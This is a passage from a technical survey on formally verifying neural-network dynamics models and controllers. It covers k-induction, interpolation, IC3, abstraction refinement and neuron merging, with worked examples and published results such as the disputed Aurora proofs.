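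So the claim holds for how widely the method applies, but much less for how many steps it can search. Searching ten steps of the moon lander, whose controller had 64 recurrent units, took more than six minutes. Between steps 4 and 10, each additional step multiplied the time by about 1.5. If that continued, 30 steps would take more than two weeks.

### How to try it on a dynamics model

Random simulation and gradient search are sensible first steps because they can find a violation without a solver. If they find none, the next step is to count the undecided ReLUs over all k steps. If there are none, the unrolled network is linear over the whole starting region, and an ordinary linear solver can complete the search. If there are a few dozen, an exact solver has a reasonable chance of completing it.

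The next step is to raise k one step at a time and record the running time. If the time grows by a steady factor, that factor gives an early estimate of how deep the search can go. If that depth is not enough, dividing the starting region into smaller boxes often helps, because each box gives tighter bounds and the boxes can run in parallel. As with the grid of cells, this takes little computation only when there are few state variables.

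## Proving safety for any number of steps

Raising k until a bounded search covers every reachable state is rarely practical, so most full proofs use an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that includes every initial state, includes no bad state, and has no transitions leading out of it. A system that starts in the set stays in it, so it never reaches a bad state.

A solver can check a proposed invariant set with three queries: whether any initial state is outside the set, whether any bad state is inside it, and whether a single step can lead from inside the set to outside. Only the third query involves the network, and it needs just one copy of the network, however long the system runs.

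The reachable states form the smallest inductive invariant, but a larger and simpler set is often enough. In the recurrent example of the previous section, linear bounds alone proved z ≤ 2 for only four steps. No step can raise the memory value z, so the set z ≤ 2 is an inductive invariant, and splitting one ReLU proves the property for any number of steps. The unit x' = ReLU(0.5x + 0.5), whose states no bounded search can cover, has the inductive invariant x < 1 in real arithmetic, because if x is below 1, so is 0.5x + 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can take x from below 1 to exactly 1, and the third query correctly finds this step.

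Finding a suitable set is difficult. The set of all states that aren't bad usually fails because it includes some unreachable state that leads to a bad one. Three methods from hardware verification deal with this problem automatically.

### k-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published k-induction in 2000. In the base case, a bounded search shows that the first k states of every path from an initial state are good. In the induction step, a solver looks for k good states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by a bad one. If there is no such sequence, the system is safe for any number of steps. The first bad state on a path would have either fewer than k states before it, which the base case rules out, or at least k good ones, which the induction step rules out.

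Suppose the three-bit network starts in 001 and must never reach 100. With k = 1, the base case holds because 001 isn't bad. The induction step fails because 011 is good and leads to 100. The network never reaches 011 from 001, but the induction step also covers unreachable states. With k = 2, the base case holds because the first two states, 001 and 010, are both good. A violation of the induction step would now need two good states before 100. The second would have to be 011, but only 100 leads to 011, and 100 is bad. No such sequence exists, so the proof is complete.

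A larger k helps because a counterexample to the induction step must pass through more good states before reaching a bad one, but the k needed can be large even for simple systems. For example, a tank loses a tenth of its water per step and starts at a level of 0.05, and levels from 0.1 to 0.2 are bad. The induction step can start from any good level, including a full tank, which passes through 16 good levels before reaching a bad one. The step therefore fails up to k = 16 and succeeds at k = 17, where the query contains 17 copies of the network. The invariant "the level is below 0.1" proves the same property with one copy.

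Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck also required the states in the sequence to be distinct. Otherwise, an unreachable loop of good states with an exit to a bad one would make the induction step fail for every k. This condition is unnecessary for a neural dynamics model without actions, because each state has only one successor and a path can't leave a loop. If such a model is safe and has finitely many states, k-induction will eventually prove it safe, though k may have to be enormous.

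With a learned model, the induction step also covers states unlike any in the training data, and a single unrealistic path from one of them to a bad state blocks the proof. Limiting the induction step to a realistic region helps, as long as the user also proves that the model never leaves that region.

### Interpolation

Kenneth McMillan's 2003 method extracts a candidate invariant from a failed search for a bug. When a solver proves that a bounded model checking formula has no solution, the method splits the formula in two after the first step. The first part describes the initial states and one transition, and the second describes the remaining transitions and the bad states. The two parts share only the variables of the state after the first step. An interpolant is a formula over those shared variables that follows from the first part and contradicts the second. The set it describes therefore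 contains every state reachable in one step, and no state in the set can reach a bad state in the remaining steps.

The program adds this set to the initial states and repeats the search. If a round adds nothing new, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant. If the search finds a path to a bad state from one of the added states, the path may be spurious, so the program starts again with a larger bound.

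In the three-bit example, the only state after one step is 010. With one more step allowed, the interpolant must exclude 100 and 011. One such interpolant is "x1 and x3 are both 0", which describes the set {000, 010}. Adding the initial state to this set gives {000, 001, 010}. All three states lead back into the larger set, so the program has found an invariant without computing the exact reachable states.

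The interpolant depends on the solver's proof, and a different interpolant might have needed more rounds. For linear constraints, a proof that no solution exists is a weighted sum of inequalities, and adding up only the weighted inequalities from the first part gives an interpolant. A network verifier that splits ReLUs produces such a proof for every branch, so the interpolant can become a large combination of inequalities.

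### IC3

Aaron Bradley's IC3, published in 2011 and also known as property-directed reachability, checks a system without unrolling it. It keeps a series of sets F0, F1, F2 and so on. F0 is the set of initial states, and each later set Fk contains every state reachable within k steps, and possibly others. Each later set is stored as a list of clauses, each excluding some states.

IC3 uses a solver to check whether any state in the latest set can reach a bad state in one step. If one can, IC3 tries to show that this state is unreachable within the given number of steps by working backwards through the states that lead to it. If this chain reaches an initial state, it is a real counterexample. Otherwise IC3 adds a clause that excludes the state, then tries to shorten the clause so that it excludes many other states too. When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an inductive invariant.

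Shortening the clauses, which the literature calls generalization, is the step that matters most. In the three-bit network with 100 as the bad state, the solver finds that 011 leads to 100. IC3 could exclude 011 alone, but it first tries to drop bits from the description:

| States to exclude | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 _ 1 (001 and 011) | Fails, because 001 is the initial state |
| 0 1 _ (010 and 011) | Fails, because 001 leads to 010 |
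| _ 1 1 (011 and 111) | Works, because no other good state leads to either |

The new clause excludes every state in which x2 and x3 are both 1. Together with "not 100", it leaves the states 000, 001, 010, 101 and 110. Each leads to a state in this set, so the set is an inductive invariant. In a circuit with hundreds of bits, a clause over only five of them excludes one state in 32, so a short list of clauses can be enough for a proof.

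IC3 quickly became important in hardware. Bradley's implementation took third place in the 2010 hardware model checking competition. In 2011, Niklas Eén, Alan Mishchenko and Robert Brayton reported that, in their experience, IC3 was stronger than interpolation on industrial problems. IC3 remains central to the field, and the model checker rIC3, which runs several variants of it alongside bounded model checking and k-induction, won the bit-level track of the 2024 competition.

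### k-induction on a trained controller

whiRL 2.0, the successor to the tool whiRL 1.0 of the previous section, added k-induction for trained controllers. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on the same three controllers, networks trained by trial and reward. The program alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time.

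One of them is Aurora, the controller for internet traffic. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes: whether delays are rising, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which data arrives. The network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output, which is positive to raise the sending rate and negative to lower it. Amir and colleagues treated every state as a possible initial state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation.

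They wanted to prove liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. The solver looks for a sequence x1, …, xk that satisfies

T(x1, x2) and … and T(x(k−1), xk), and none of x1, …, xk is good

If there is none, every run reaches a good state within k states, wherever it starts. Amir and colleagues reported two such proofs for Aurora. The first, at k = 2, took a few seconds and was meant to show that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. The second, at k = 5, took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer and was meant to show that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor.

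The overlap between consecutive inputs makes these queries smaller. Each new input keeps nine of the ten previous measurements and adds one, which has three values. Five separate inputs would have 150 free values, but five overlapping ones have only 30 + 4 × 3 = 42. The overlap also helps induction by limiting which inputs can follow each other. The model places few other restrictions on how the internet behaves, so without the overlap almost any input could follow any other. A single undesirable state could then repeat forever, and no k would give a proof.

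### Two disputed proofs

Evidence from Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) contradicts both of these results. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, they rechecked the Aurora properties with their own tool, Reinfier, and listed "eventually raises its rate" as a property that both Reinfier and whiRL had refuted. The violation is a loop, and repeating it gives a sequence of any length without a good state. The query at k = 2 therefore has a solution and can't yield a proof.

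whiRL and Reinfier did agree that Aurora eventually changes its rate in excellent conditions. Slides by Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, so their paper probably attached the proof at k = 2 to the wrong one.

Reinfier found a violation of the property that the 4.5-hour proof was meant to establish, and Yang and colleagues report that the whiRL team confirmed the mistake. They attribute the mistake to an incorrect encoding of the property. The property required Aurora to lower its sending rate once it sent at least twice as much as arrived, a sending ratio of 2 or more. With sending ratios capped at 100, Reinfier could prove this only if all of them were above about 50.

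A solver also reports "no solution" if the constraints contradict each other by accident. Removing the property from the query and checking that the solver can then find an ordinary path helps catch this mistake. A stronger test is to plant a known violation in the network and check that the solver finds it.

Some proofs also cover fewer cases than their descriptions suggest. With k = 1, whiRL 2.0 took about 20 minutes to prove that Pensieve, the controller for streamed video, avoids the highest quality when downloads are slow. The formal statement gives all eight recent downloads the same duration, one of 111 values from 4 to 15 seconds in increments of 0.1 seconds. The proof doesn't cover mixed histories, such as seven slow downloads and one fast one.

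Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, raise a related objection. They argue that tools like whiRL check behaviour only around fixed inputs that an expert has to choose. This describes the Pensieve check better than the Aurora property for poor conditions, which has no upper limit on the sending ratio. As an alternative, they compare two runs of the same network π on related inputs. One requirement has the form

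π(x + s) − π(x) ≤ d

for every state x in the operating range and every small increase s in one input. With packet loss as that input, it means that more loss never raises the sending rate by more than d. Such a statement covers far more states, but it concerns a single decision. It could support an induction proof without replacing one.

### Finding bounds by binary search

whiRL 2.0 also searches for invariants, with some help from the user. The user fixes the form of the statement and leaves one number open. For Aurora, one such statement was "the rate always falls if every recent sending ratio lies between L and P". The user chooses P, and the program looks for the smallest L that makes the statement true.

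Suppose P is 100. The program uses a network verifier to check whether any input with ratios between 50.5 and 100 fails to lower the rate. If so, L must be higher, and the program tries 75.25 next. If not, L can be lower. This works because narrowing the range cannot add violations. Seven queries determine L to within 1, and the search took a few seconds. A second search fixed the inputs at excellent conditions and found a limit on how sharply Aurora could wrongly cut its rate.

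These results are weaker than the inductive invariants that IC3 produces. They relate one input of the network to its output, so they hold at every step where the input is in range, but they don't show which inputs the system can reach. However, they take little compute and can show what a network has learned. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data. Although the copies reached about the same reward, some failed only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest, while others failed whenever ratios exceeded a fixed value.

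Reinfier extends the search to several unknown numbers at once. The user writes the property as a template in a small Python-like language, and the program finds the values at which the property switches from true to false. Yang and colleagues built this into a training loop that verifies the network, adjusts the reward and trains again, and tested it on control tasks with two to four state variables. Training and verification together took between 84 and 878 seconds per run, with no separate figure for verification, compared with 33 to 197 seconds for ordinary training. All the resulting networks satisfied their properties, but several of the properties concerned only a single decision.

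### Leaving out inputs

whiRL 2.0 can also let selected inputs take any value, regardless of what the rest of the system is doing. This is a sound abstraction, so a successful proof shows that those inputs don't matter for the property. If the result is a spurious counterexample, the program returns to the original query.

Amir and colleagues used this on DeepRM, the job scheduler. At each step, it either starts one of five queued jobs or waits. Earlier checks had found individual cases where it tried to start a job when the cluster was full. With the 20 inputs for processor and memory use left free, whiRL 2.0 proved in a few seconds that if all five jobs are identical, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. The earlier counterexamples therefore reflected its normal behaviour.

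Showing that an input doesn't affect a property may be the most useful kind of result for someone with a large dynamics model, because every later query has one fewer variable. A quick way to find candidates is to vary one input at random while holding the others fixed and see whether the property's outcome ever changes.

### Working backwards from the bad states

Reachability tools for continuous systems mostly compute forwards from the initial states. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, also compute backwards from the bad states. The systems they verify combine a trained controller with known equations of motion. For each state variable, a mixed-integer solver finds the lowest and highest values among states that could become bad in one step, which gives a box containing all such states. The program then repeats the calculation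 inside that box, where its approximation of the equations is tighter. On the aircraft task, this refinement made the computed set of states that could become bad about 200 times smaller.

FABRIC covers most of the steps forwards and the last few backwards. If no forward set contains a bad state and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set, the system is safe for the combined number of steps. The times in the table are for the largest controller on each task. A forward-only run also checks whether the system reaches its goal, but FABRIC needs a separate run to check this.

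| Task | State variables | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC: safety | FABRIC: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| Car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

The gain is clear on the car, where three backward steps replaced the hardest part of a long forward calculation. On the aircraft, FABRIC was faster than a forward-only run when checking safety alone, but took twice as long when answering both questions together.

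FABRIC's proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. Backward computation could prove safety for any number of steps if the set of dangerous states ever contains all of its own predecessors and no initial state. Everything outside the set is then an inductive invariant.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) confirm in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that multi-step proofs are still unusual. Nearly all the formal tools they cover check one decision at a time, and they identify the computation required as the main limit on checking more steps. They do not list IC3 among the methods.

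### Would IC3 work on a dense network?

IC3 uses only single-step queries, which should suit neural networks very well because verifiers handle one pass through a network far better than several passes unrolled together. For Aurora, each query would have 48 ReLUs, compared with 240 for k-induction at k = 5.

IC3 is likely to generalize poorly on fully connected networks. In a circuit, the next value of a bit often depends on only a few current bits. If a state leads to a bad one, IC3 can ignore the bits that had no influence and treat a large group of states as one case. In a fully connected network, every bit can have an influence. If a neuron outputs 1 only when at least 50 of its 100 inputs are 1, at least 50 inputs must be fixed to guarantee that output. The resulting group contains at most one state in 2^50, or about one in 10^15, so IC3 could end up excluding tiny groups one after another.

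Full connection doesn't always prevent generalization. Every neuron in the three-bit network reads every bit, yet IC3 could still drop one of three bits from its clause, because generalization depends on which states are reachable as well as on the wiring. The form of the clauses is a more basic obstacle. A natural invariant for a network of threshold units might be "fewer than 50 of these 100 bits are 1". A single linear inequality can express this, but clauses over single bits require a separate clause for each choice of 50 bits, about 10^29 in all.

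Versions of IC3 for SMT solvers can learn linear inequalities, so they look more promising for networks than the original IC3. ReLUs would still make the problem difficult, because the states that lead to a given bad region can form a separate piece for each pattern of active and inactive units, and a learned inequality that covers only one piece excludes little.

A user can test whether IC3 is likely to work before building anything. They can first find a state that leads to a bad one, then free its bits one at a time, keeping each bit free only if a solver confirms that every state in the enlarged group still leads to a bad one. IC3 may work if only a few bits need to stay fixed, but if most of them do, it will probably behave like enumeration. For real-valued states, the equivalent test is how far the user can widen a box around the state while every state inside it still leads to a bad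 one.

### Invariants proposed by machines

Three queries determine whether an invariant is valid, regardless of who or what proposed it. A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof, as long as the encoding is correct and the solver is sound.

One approach is to train a second network, V, as the proposal. The invariant is the set of states where V(s) ≤ 0, and for a dynamics model N the conditions become:

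- V(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state
- V(s) > 0 for every bad state
- if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(N(s)) ≤ 0

Each violation the solver finds is added to V's training examples. Marzari and colleagues warn that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", because the solver must also analyze V. This is manageable for small networks, such as the safety certificates in the 2025 verification competition, where α,β-CROWN solved every problem.

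Language models can also propose invariants, though most of this work concerns ordinary programs. In Lemur, which Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska presented in 2024, a language model suggests properties of a program's loops and a conventional verifier checks them. On InvBench, a 2025 benchmark by Anjiang Wei and colleagues, the language-model tools of that time showed no significant advantage over an established verifier. Models have become much stronger since then, so this result is weak evidence of what current ones could do. A program's text contains hints, such as variable names and loop conditions, that a table of trained weights lacks. For a dynamics model, a language model would therefore probably do better with a description of the physical system, from which it could suggest that a water level never rises or that energy never exceeds its starting value.

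Such inequalities can survive small training errors that break the exact regularities many other techniques need. In the two-tank example, suppose both levels start below 0.6 and a level of 0.8 is bad. The candidate invariant "both levels are at most 0.7" holds for the true system, because one step reduces 0.7 to 0.63. The trained network with a' = 0.901a + 0.002b makes the tanks slightly dependent on each other, but the next level is still at most about 0.632. The invariant still holds because this is well below 0.7.

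Simulation can test this margin before the user runs a solver. The user samples states throughout the candidate set, especially near its edge, runs the network for one step from each, and records how close the results come to leaving the set. If some states leave, gradient search can show how far outside they go. The user can then adjust the set or try k = 2, which works for some candidates that fail with a single step. If no sampled state leaves and the margin is wide, the exact query has a good chance of succeeding, and even loose bounds may be enough for the proof.

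## Leaving out detail and refining where needed

The invariant "both levels are at most 0.7" proves the two tanks safe without recording the exact level of either. Many proofs need only a small part of the information in a state, so leaving out the rest can save a lot of work. But the user rarely knows in advance which part matters. One can delete only what certainly has no effect, or leave out too much, look at the resulting false alarms, and put back the details that would have prevented them.

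### Cone of influence

Cone-of-influence reduction deletes variables that can't affect the property. It starts with the variables in the property and repeatedly adds any variable that helps determine the next value of one already included. When there are no more to add, it deletes the rest. The reduction is exact, so it never causes a spurious counterexample.

The reduction removes nothing in a fully connected network, because the set contains all the variables after one round. Even in the three-bit network, checking a property of x1 alone requires keeping x2 and x3. The reduction also keeps variables whose effects cancel out, such as b in the rule for a' in the first water-tank network.

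Removing most of the weights may not help either. Suppose a network has 20 state variables and 100 hidden units, and a random tenth of its connections remain. Each output still depends on about 63% of the state variables after one step, and almost certainly on all of them after two.

A user can still drop a variable whose influence is small, but the model is then no longer exact. In the trained tank model a' = 0.901a + 0.002b, the level b lies between 0 and 1, so its term adds at most 0.002. Replacing the term with an unknown number between 0 and 0.002 removes b from the model and gives a sound abstraction. If a starts below 0.6 and a level of 0.8 is bad, this abstraction is enough to prove that a never reaches 0.8. whiRL 2.0 used a cruder version of the same idea by letting selected inputs take any value.

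### Predicate abstraction

A predicate is a true-or-false statement about a state, such as "x2 and x3 are both 1" or "tank a is fuller than tank b". Predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, keeps only the truth values of a chosen list of predicates. Each combination of truth values is an abstract state, so n predicates give at most 2^n abstract states. For each pair of abstract states, a solver checks whether any original state in the first can lead to one in the second. If so, the abstraction gets a transition from the first to the second.

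The cells of a grid are a special case, in which every predicate compares one variable with a constant. General predicates can require far fewer cells. The predicate "a is greater than b" divides the square of possible tank levels along its diagonal, which a grid can only approximate with many small cells.

The text of a program or circuit contains conditions that can serve as predicates. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) take predicates from the property and from the conditions that decide what the design does next. In one of their small examples, the only conditions on the variables x and y are x < y, x = y and y = 2. If both variables range from 0 to 3, their 16 combinations fall into six groups. The only such conditions in a trained network are the thresholds of its units, and there may be thousands of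 them.

### Abstract, check, replay, refine

The first choice of predicates is often too coarse. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) corrects it automatically. The program builds an abstraction and checks it. If the abstraction is safe, so is the original system. If not, the program replays the abstract counterexample in the original system to see whether it is real.

The replay starts with all the initial states in the first abstract state of the path. It computes their successors, keeps those in the second abstract state, and repeats this step along the rest of the path. If any states are left at the end, the counterexample is real. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the last abstract state the replay reached is too coarse. Some of its members are reachable along the path but have no successor in the next abstract state, while others have such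 a successor but aren't reachable that way. Refinement separates these two groups, and the program then checks the new abstraction.

Suppose the three-bit network starts in 001 and the property is that x1 never becomes 1. The first abstraction tracks only x1. It has a transition from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1, because 011 leads to 100, so checking it produces a one-step counterexample. In the full network, however, 001 leads to 010, where x1 is still 0, so the counterexample is spurious.

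Refinement has to separate 001 from 011. The rule for x1 is a majority vote, so when x1 = 0 it can only give 1 if x2 and x3 are both 1. This suggests adding the predicate "x2 and x3", which leaves 000, 001 and 010 together in one abstract state and puts 011 in another. The network maps 000 to itself and swaps 001 with 010, so the abstract state containing these three leads only to itself. This proves that x1 never becomes 1. The set {000, 001, 010} is the same inductive invariant that interpolation produced in the previous section.

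A different predicate could have made the proof longer. "x2 is 1" also separates 001 from 011, but it leaves 010 and 011 together, which causes another spurious counterexample. Separating those two requires x3, and the abstraction then tracks all three bits, making it no smaller than the original network. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so their program uses a faster method that may split states more finely than necessary.

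### Results on circuits and device drivers

Clarke and colleagues added the loop to NuSMV, a newer version of the BDD-based model checker SMV, and compared the loop with cone-of-influence reduction on seven designs. The table shows five of the seven, including three industrial designs from the chip-software company Synopsys. Times are in seconds, measured on a 200 MHz computer.

| Design | Variables | Removed by cone of influence | Abstracted by the loop | Time, cone of influence | Time, loop |
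|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 40 | 30 | 34–39 | 35 | 30 |
| PCI bus | 50 | 4 | 12–13 | 2,343 | 546 |
| Industrial 1 | 72 | 0 | 50 | 99 | 9 |
| Industrial 2 | 101 | 0 | 84 | 486 | 33 |
| Industrial 3 | 190 | 0 | 173 | 617 | 15 |

Cone of influence removed nothing from the industrial designs, but the refinement loop could simplify most of their variables, because a variable can affect a property without its exact value mattering. This is also the best hope for dense networks. The paper's own figures show that memory use during the search fell by a factor of between 2 and 7 for six of the seven designs, less than the order of magnitude it describes.

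The largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 61,500 lines of code. Two leading model checkers failed on it. The new program abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, needed three refinements, and found a previously unknown bug. Much of the abstraction was manual, however. Leaving out whole units had already reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path by hand, leaving about 500.

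Predicate abstraction became best known through its use on software. Thomas Ball, Sriram Rajamani and colleagues at Microsoft built SLAM to check Windows device drivers, which are programs that operate hardware such as printers and network cards. A typical rule is that a driver must not acquire a lock it already holds. SLAM replaces the driver's C code with a program that has the same branches and loops but whose only variables are predicates. It then runs the refinement loop, adding predicates until it proves the rule holds, finds a real violation or gives up. Microsoft distributed SLAM to driver developers as part of the Static Driver Verifier. In 2010, SLAM's developers reported that a new version had cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for one major class of drivers.

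This method suits drivers because the rules concern the order of a few operations, and most of a driver's data doesn't affect that order. In a trained network, nearly every number has some effect on the result, so the method's usefulness depends on how much of that effect can be left out of the proof.

### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the refinement loop to the network instead of its states. It replaces the network N with a smaller network M whose output is never lower than N's. If M's output never exceeds a limit c for the inputs in question, neither does N's.

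Merging two neurons safely requires knowing whether each one raises or lowers the output. The program first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value can only raise the output or only lower it. The split leaves the function unchanged but makes the network up to four times larger. The program can then merge any two neurons in the same layer whose outgoing weights have the same sign and which affect the output in the same direction. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Its incoming weights are the larger of each old pair if the neurons raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it.

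For example, take two neurons whose combined effect on the output is

8·ReLU(4x1 − x2) + 4·ReLU(2x1 − 3x2)

The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weights, 4 and −1, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 12, so it contributes 12·ReLU(4x1 − x2). This is never less than the original contribution as long as x1 and x2 aren't negative. Hidden layers after the first meet this condition because their inputs are ReLU outputs, but state variables that can be negative need to be shifted first. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the merged neuron gives 48 instead of 40. This difference doesn't matter when proving that the output stays below 50, but with a limit of 45 it would produce a spurious counterexample. The program would then split merged neurons again, starting with those that seem to have contributed most to the error.

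The experiments used 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden. Elboher and colleagues compared the verifier Marabou alone with Marabou inside the refinement loop, allowing up to 20 hours per query. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved.

| | Turning advice | Robustness to small input changes |
|---|---|---|
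| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of final network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

Merging usually made the robustness queries much faster to solve, but left 88 more of them unsolved. On the turning-advice queries, the initial splitting made the final network larger than the original on average, but it was still easier to verify. Starting with at most four neurons per layer was almost always better than stopping the merging earlier. The comparison is with a verifier from 2019, and the best newer tools solved every collision-avoidance problem in the 2025 competition, so merging is less useful on networks of this size.

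Later work changed how the program merges and refines. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) also deletes neurons, and restores or splits whichever ones recover the most accuracy on the spurious counterexample. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives a small example of refinement in which, for one input, the original network outputs −6, a network with two merged pairs outputs 6, and a partly refined network outputs 1. CORA, one of the verifiers in the 2025 competition, can instead merge neurons that have similar bounds over the given inputs, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

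The collision-avoidance networks choose actions, and these proofs cover a single evaluation of the network, with no model of how the aircraft moves. The method could still help with a learned dynamics model, because checking an inductive invariant takes only one step. For the invariant "both levels are at most 0.7", each level needs its own smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Feeding these outputs back in for a second step is not generally sound, since a higher value of one variable may lower the next value of another. Further steps would need an upper and a lower network for every variable, and the resulting boxes would grow at each step, as in bound propagation.

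### Predicates for neural policies

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies predicate abstraction to whole runs of a system controlled by a neural network. The system's state variables are bounded integers. A trained ReLU network, called the policy, chooses an action in each state, and hand-written rules give the possible results. The abstraction includes a transition for an action only if the policy chooses that action in at least one of the original states grouped into the transition's starting state. Each solver query therefore contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step.

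The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units and controlled planning tasks such as stacking blocks and solving a sliding puzzle with eight tiles. The researchers supplied the predicates, each comparing one variable with a constant. With few predicates, each abstract state covered a large region and queries about the network took a long time, but adding many made the number of abstract states explode. An intermediate number usually worked best. On the block tasks, the method proved the policies safe once the predicates captured everything except the variables that record costs. In a car-racing task, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, while explicit search verified each policy in under a second.

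*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added the refinement loop, so that the program finds the predicates itself. A counterexample can now also be spurious because the policy would choose a different action. Suppose the replay reaches a state with x = 3 where the policy moves left, but the abstract path needs it to move right. The abstraction allowed this only because the policy moves right in another state of the same group, where x = 5. The program adds the predicate "x < 5" to separate the two states. It also traces this predicate back through the earlier steps of the path, so that the abstraction can rule out the route to the wrong state.

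The program had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each of 27 policies. It proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. These are some of the results for policies that ignore the cost of moves:

| Task | Units per hidden layer | Result | Time | Predicates | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | Safe | 9 s | 19 | 10 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | Safe | 82 s | 20 | 10 |
| 6 blocks | 16 | Safe | 255 s | 40 | 23 |
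| 6 blocks | 64 | Safe | 5,934 s | 34 | 19 |
| 8 blocks | 16 | Safe | 29,156 s | 64 | 32 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | Undecided | over 12 h | 63 | 36 |
| Sliding puzzle | 64 | Safe | 42,286 s | 128 | 66 |

Two more blocks or a wider network could multiply the time by 20 or more. Even so, general-purpose tools did worse. The researchers also gave the policies, written as ordinary constraints, to the model checker nuXmv. None of its methods proved any policy safe. Its version of IC3 didn't finish on any of them, which supports the previous section's doubts about IC3 on dense networks. nuXmv sometimes found violations faster, but all of these were at most four steps long.

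The most recent version allows actions with random results and calculates how likely the system is to reach a bad state. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) report that it finished on 16 of 32 policies. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours to narrow the worst-case probability of a bad state to between 0.17 and 0.19. For several puzzle policies, the range was still 0.1 to 1 after 12 hours.

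### If the network is the transition function

In all the Saarland experiments, only the policy was learned. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the need for a formal model of the environment as a limitation of the method. A neural dynamics model would provide such a model but make refinement harder.

Predicates become hard to work with when traced backwards through a neural network. With a rule such as "x decreases by 1", the predicate x ≥ 3 becomes x ≥ 4 one step earlier, which is just as simple. If a network N computes the next state, the predicate becomes N(x) ≥ 3, which contains the whole network. Ten steps earlier it contains ten copies of the network, so the method loses its advantage over bounded model checking. A program can avoid this by using only simple cuts, such as "x < 5", to separate the states it reached from those that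 caused the false transition. It then usually needs more cuts, because the true boundary between the two groups can bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The selective cell splitting of Adams and colleagues refines with simple cuts, and it worked on small models with learned dynamics.

### How failure shows

With a finite number of states, refinement always ends in principle, but it may end only when the abstraction is as detailed as the original. For neuron merging, that means going back to the full network after the initial splitting, which wastes all the earlier queries. One can check for this risk by running the most heavily merged network on a few thousand random states. If it breaks the limit on many of them although the original network doesn't, refinement will probably have to undo most of the merging. This is a better warning than the merged network's size, which can exceed the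 original's without indicating failure, as the turning-advice queries show.

With real numbers, the loop may never end. In the draining tank from the k-induction example, levels between 0.1 and 0.2 are bad. Tracing the bad levels back one step at a time gives a predicate for levels between about 0.11 and 0.22, then one for levels between about 0.12 and 0.25, and so on. The program needs 16 such predicates to complete the proof if the tank holds at most 1, and infinitely many if the level has no upper limit. The invariant "the level is below 0.1" makes all of them unnecessary.

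The user can recognize this problem by watching the predicates the program adds. If each is a slightly shifted copy of the last, and the spurious counterexamples get one step longer each time, more computing time is unlikely to help. A person can often see the limit that the series never reaches and add it by hand. Interpolation can also supply predicates, which are sometimes more general because they are derived from the reason the replay failed.

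## Merging symmetric states

Symmetry reduction saves work by skipping repetitions, whereas refinement leaves out details that a proof doesn't need. If two tanks are interchangeable, a system starting with levels of 0.3 and 0.7 behaves the same as one starting with 0.7 and 0.3, except that the tanks are swapped, so a model checker only has to explore one of these states. According to Miller, Donaldson and Calder's survey, *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*, protocols and multiprocessors contain many identical parts, and several widely used model checkers take advantage of this. A trained network seldom has an exact symmetry unless someone builds it in, and treating an approximate symmetry as exact can make the checker miss a bad state.

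### Orbits and the quotient system

A symmetry of a transition system is a one-to-one renaming σ of its states that preserves the transitions, so whenever s can lead to t, σ(s) can lead to σ(t). The orbit of a state is the set of states that the symmetries can map it to. The quotient system has one state per orbit, and one orbit can lead to another if some member of the first can lead to some member of the second.

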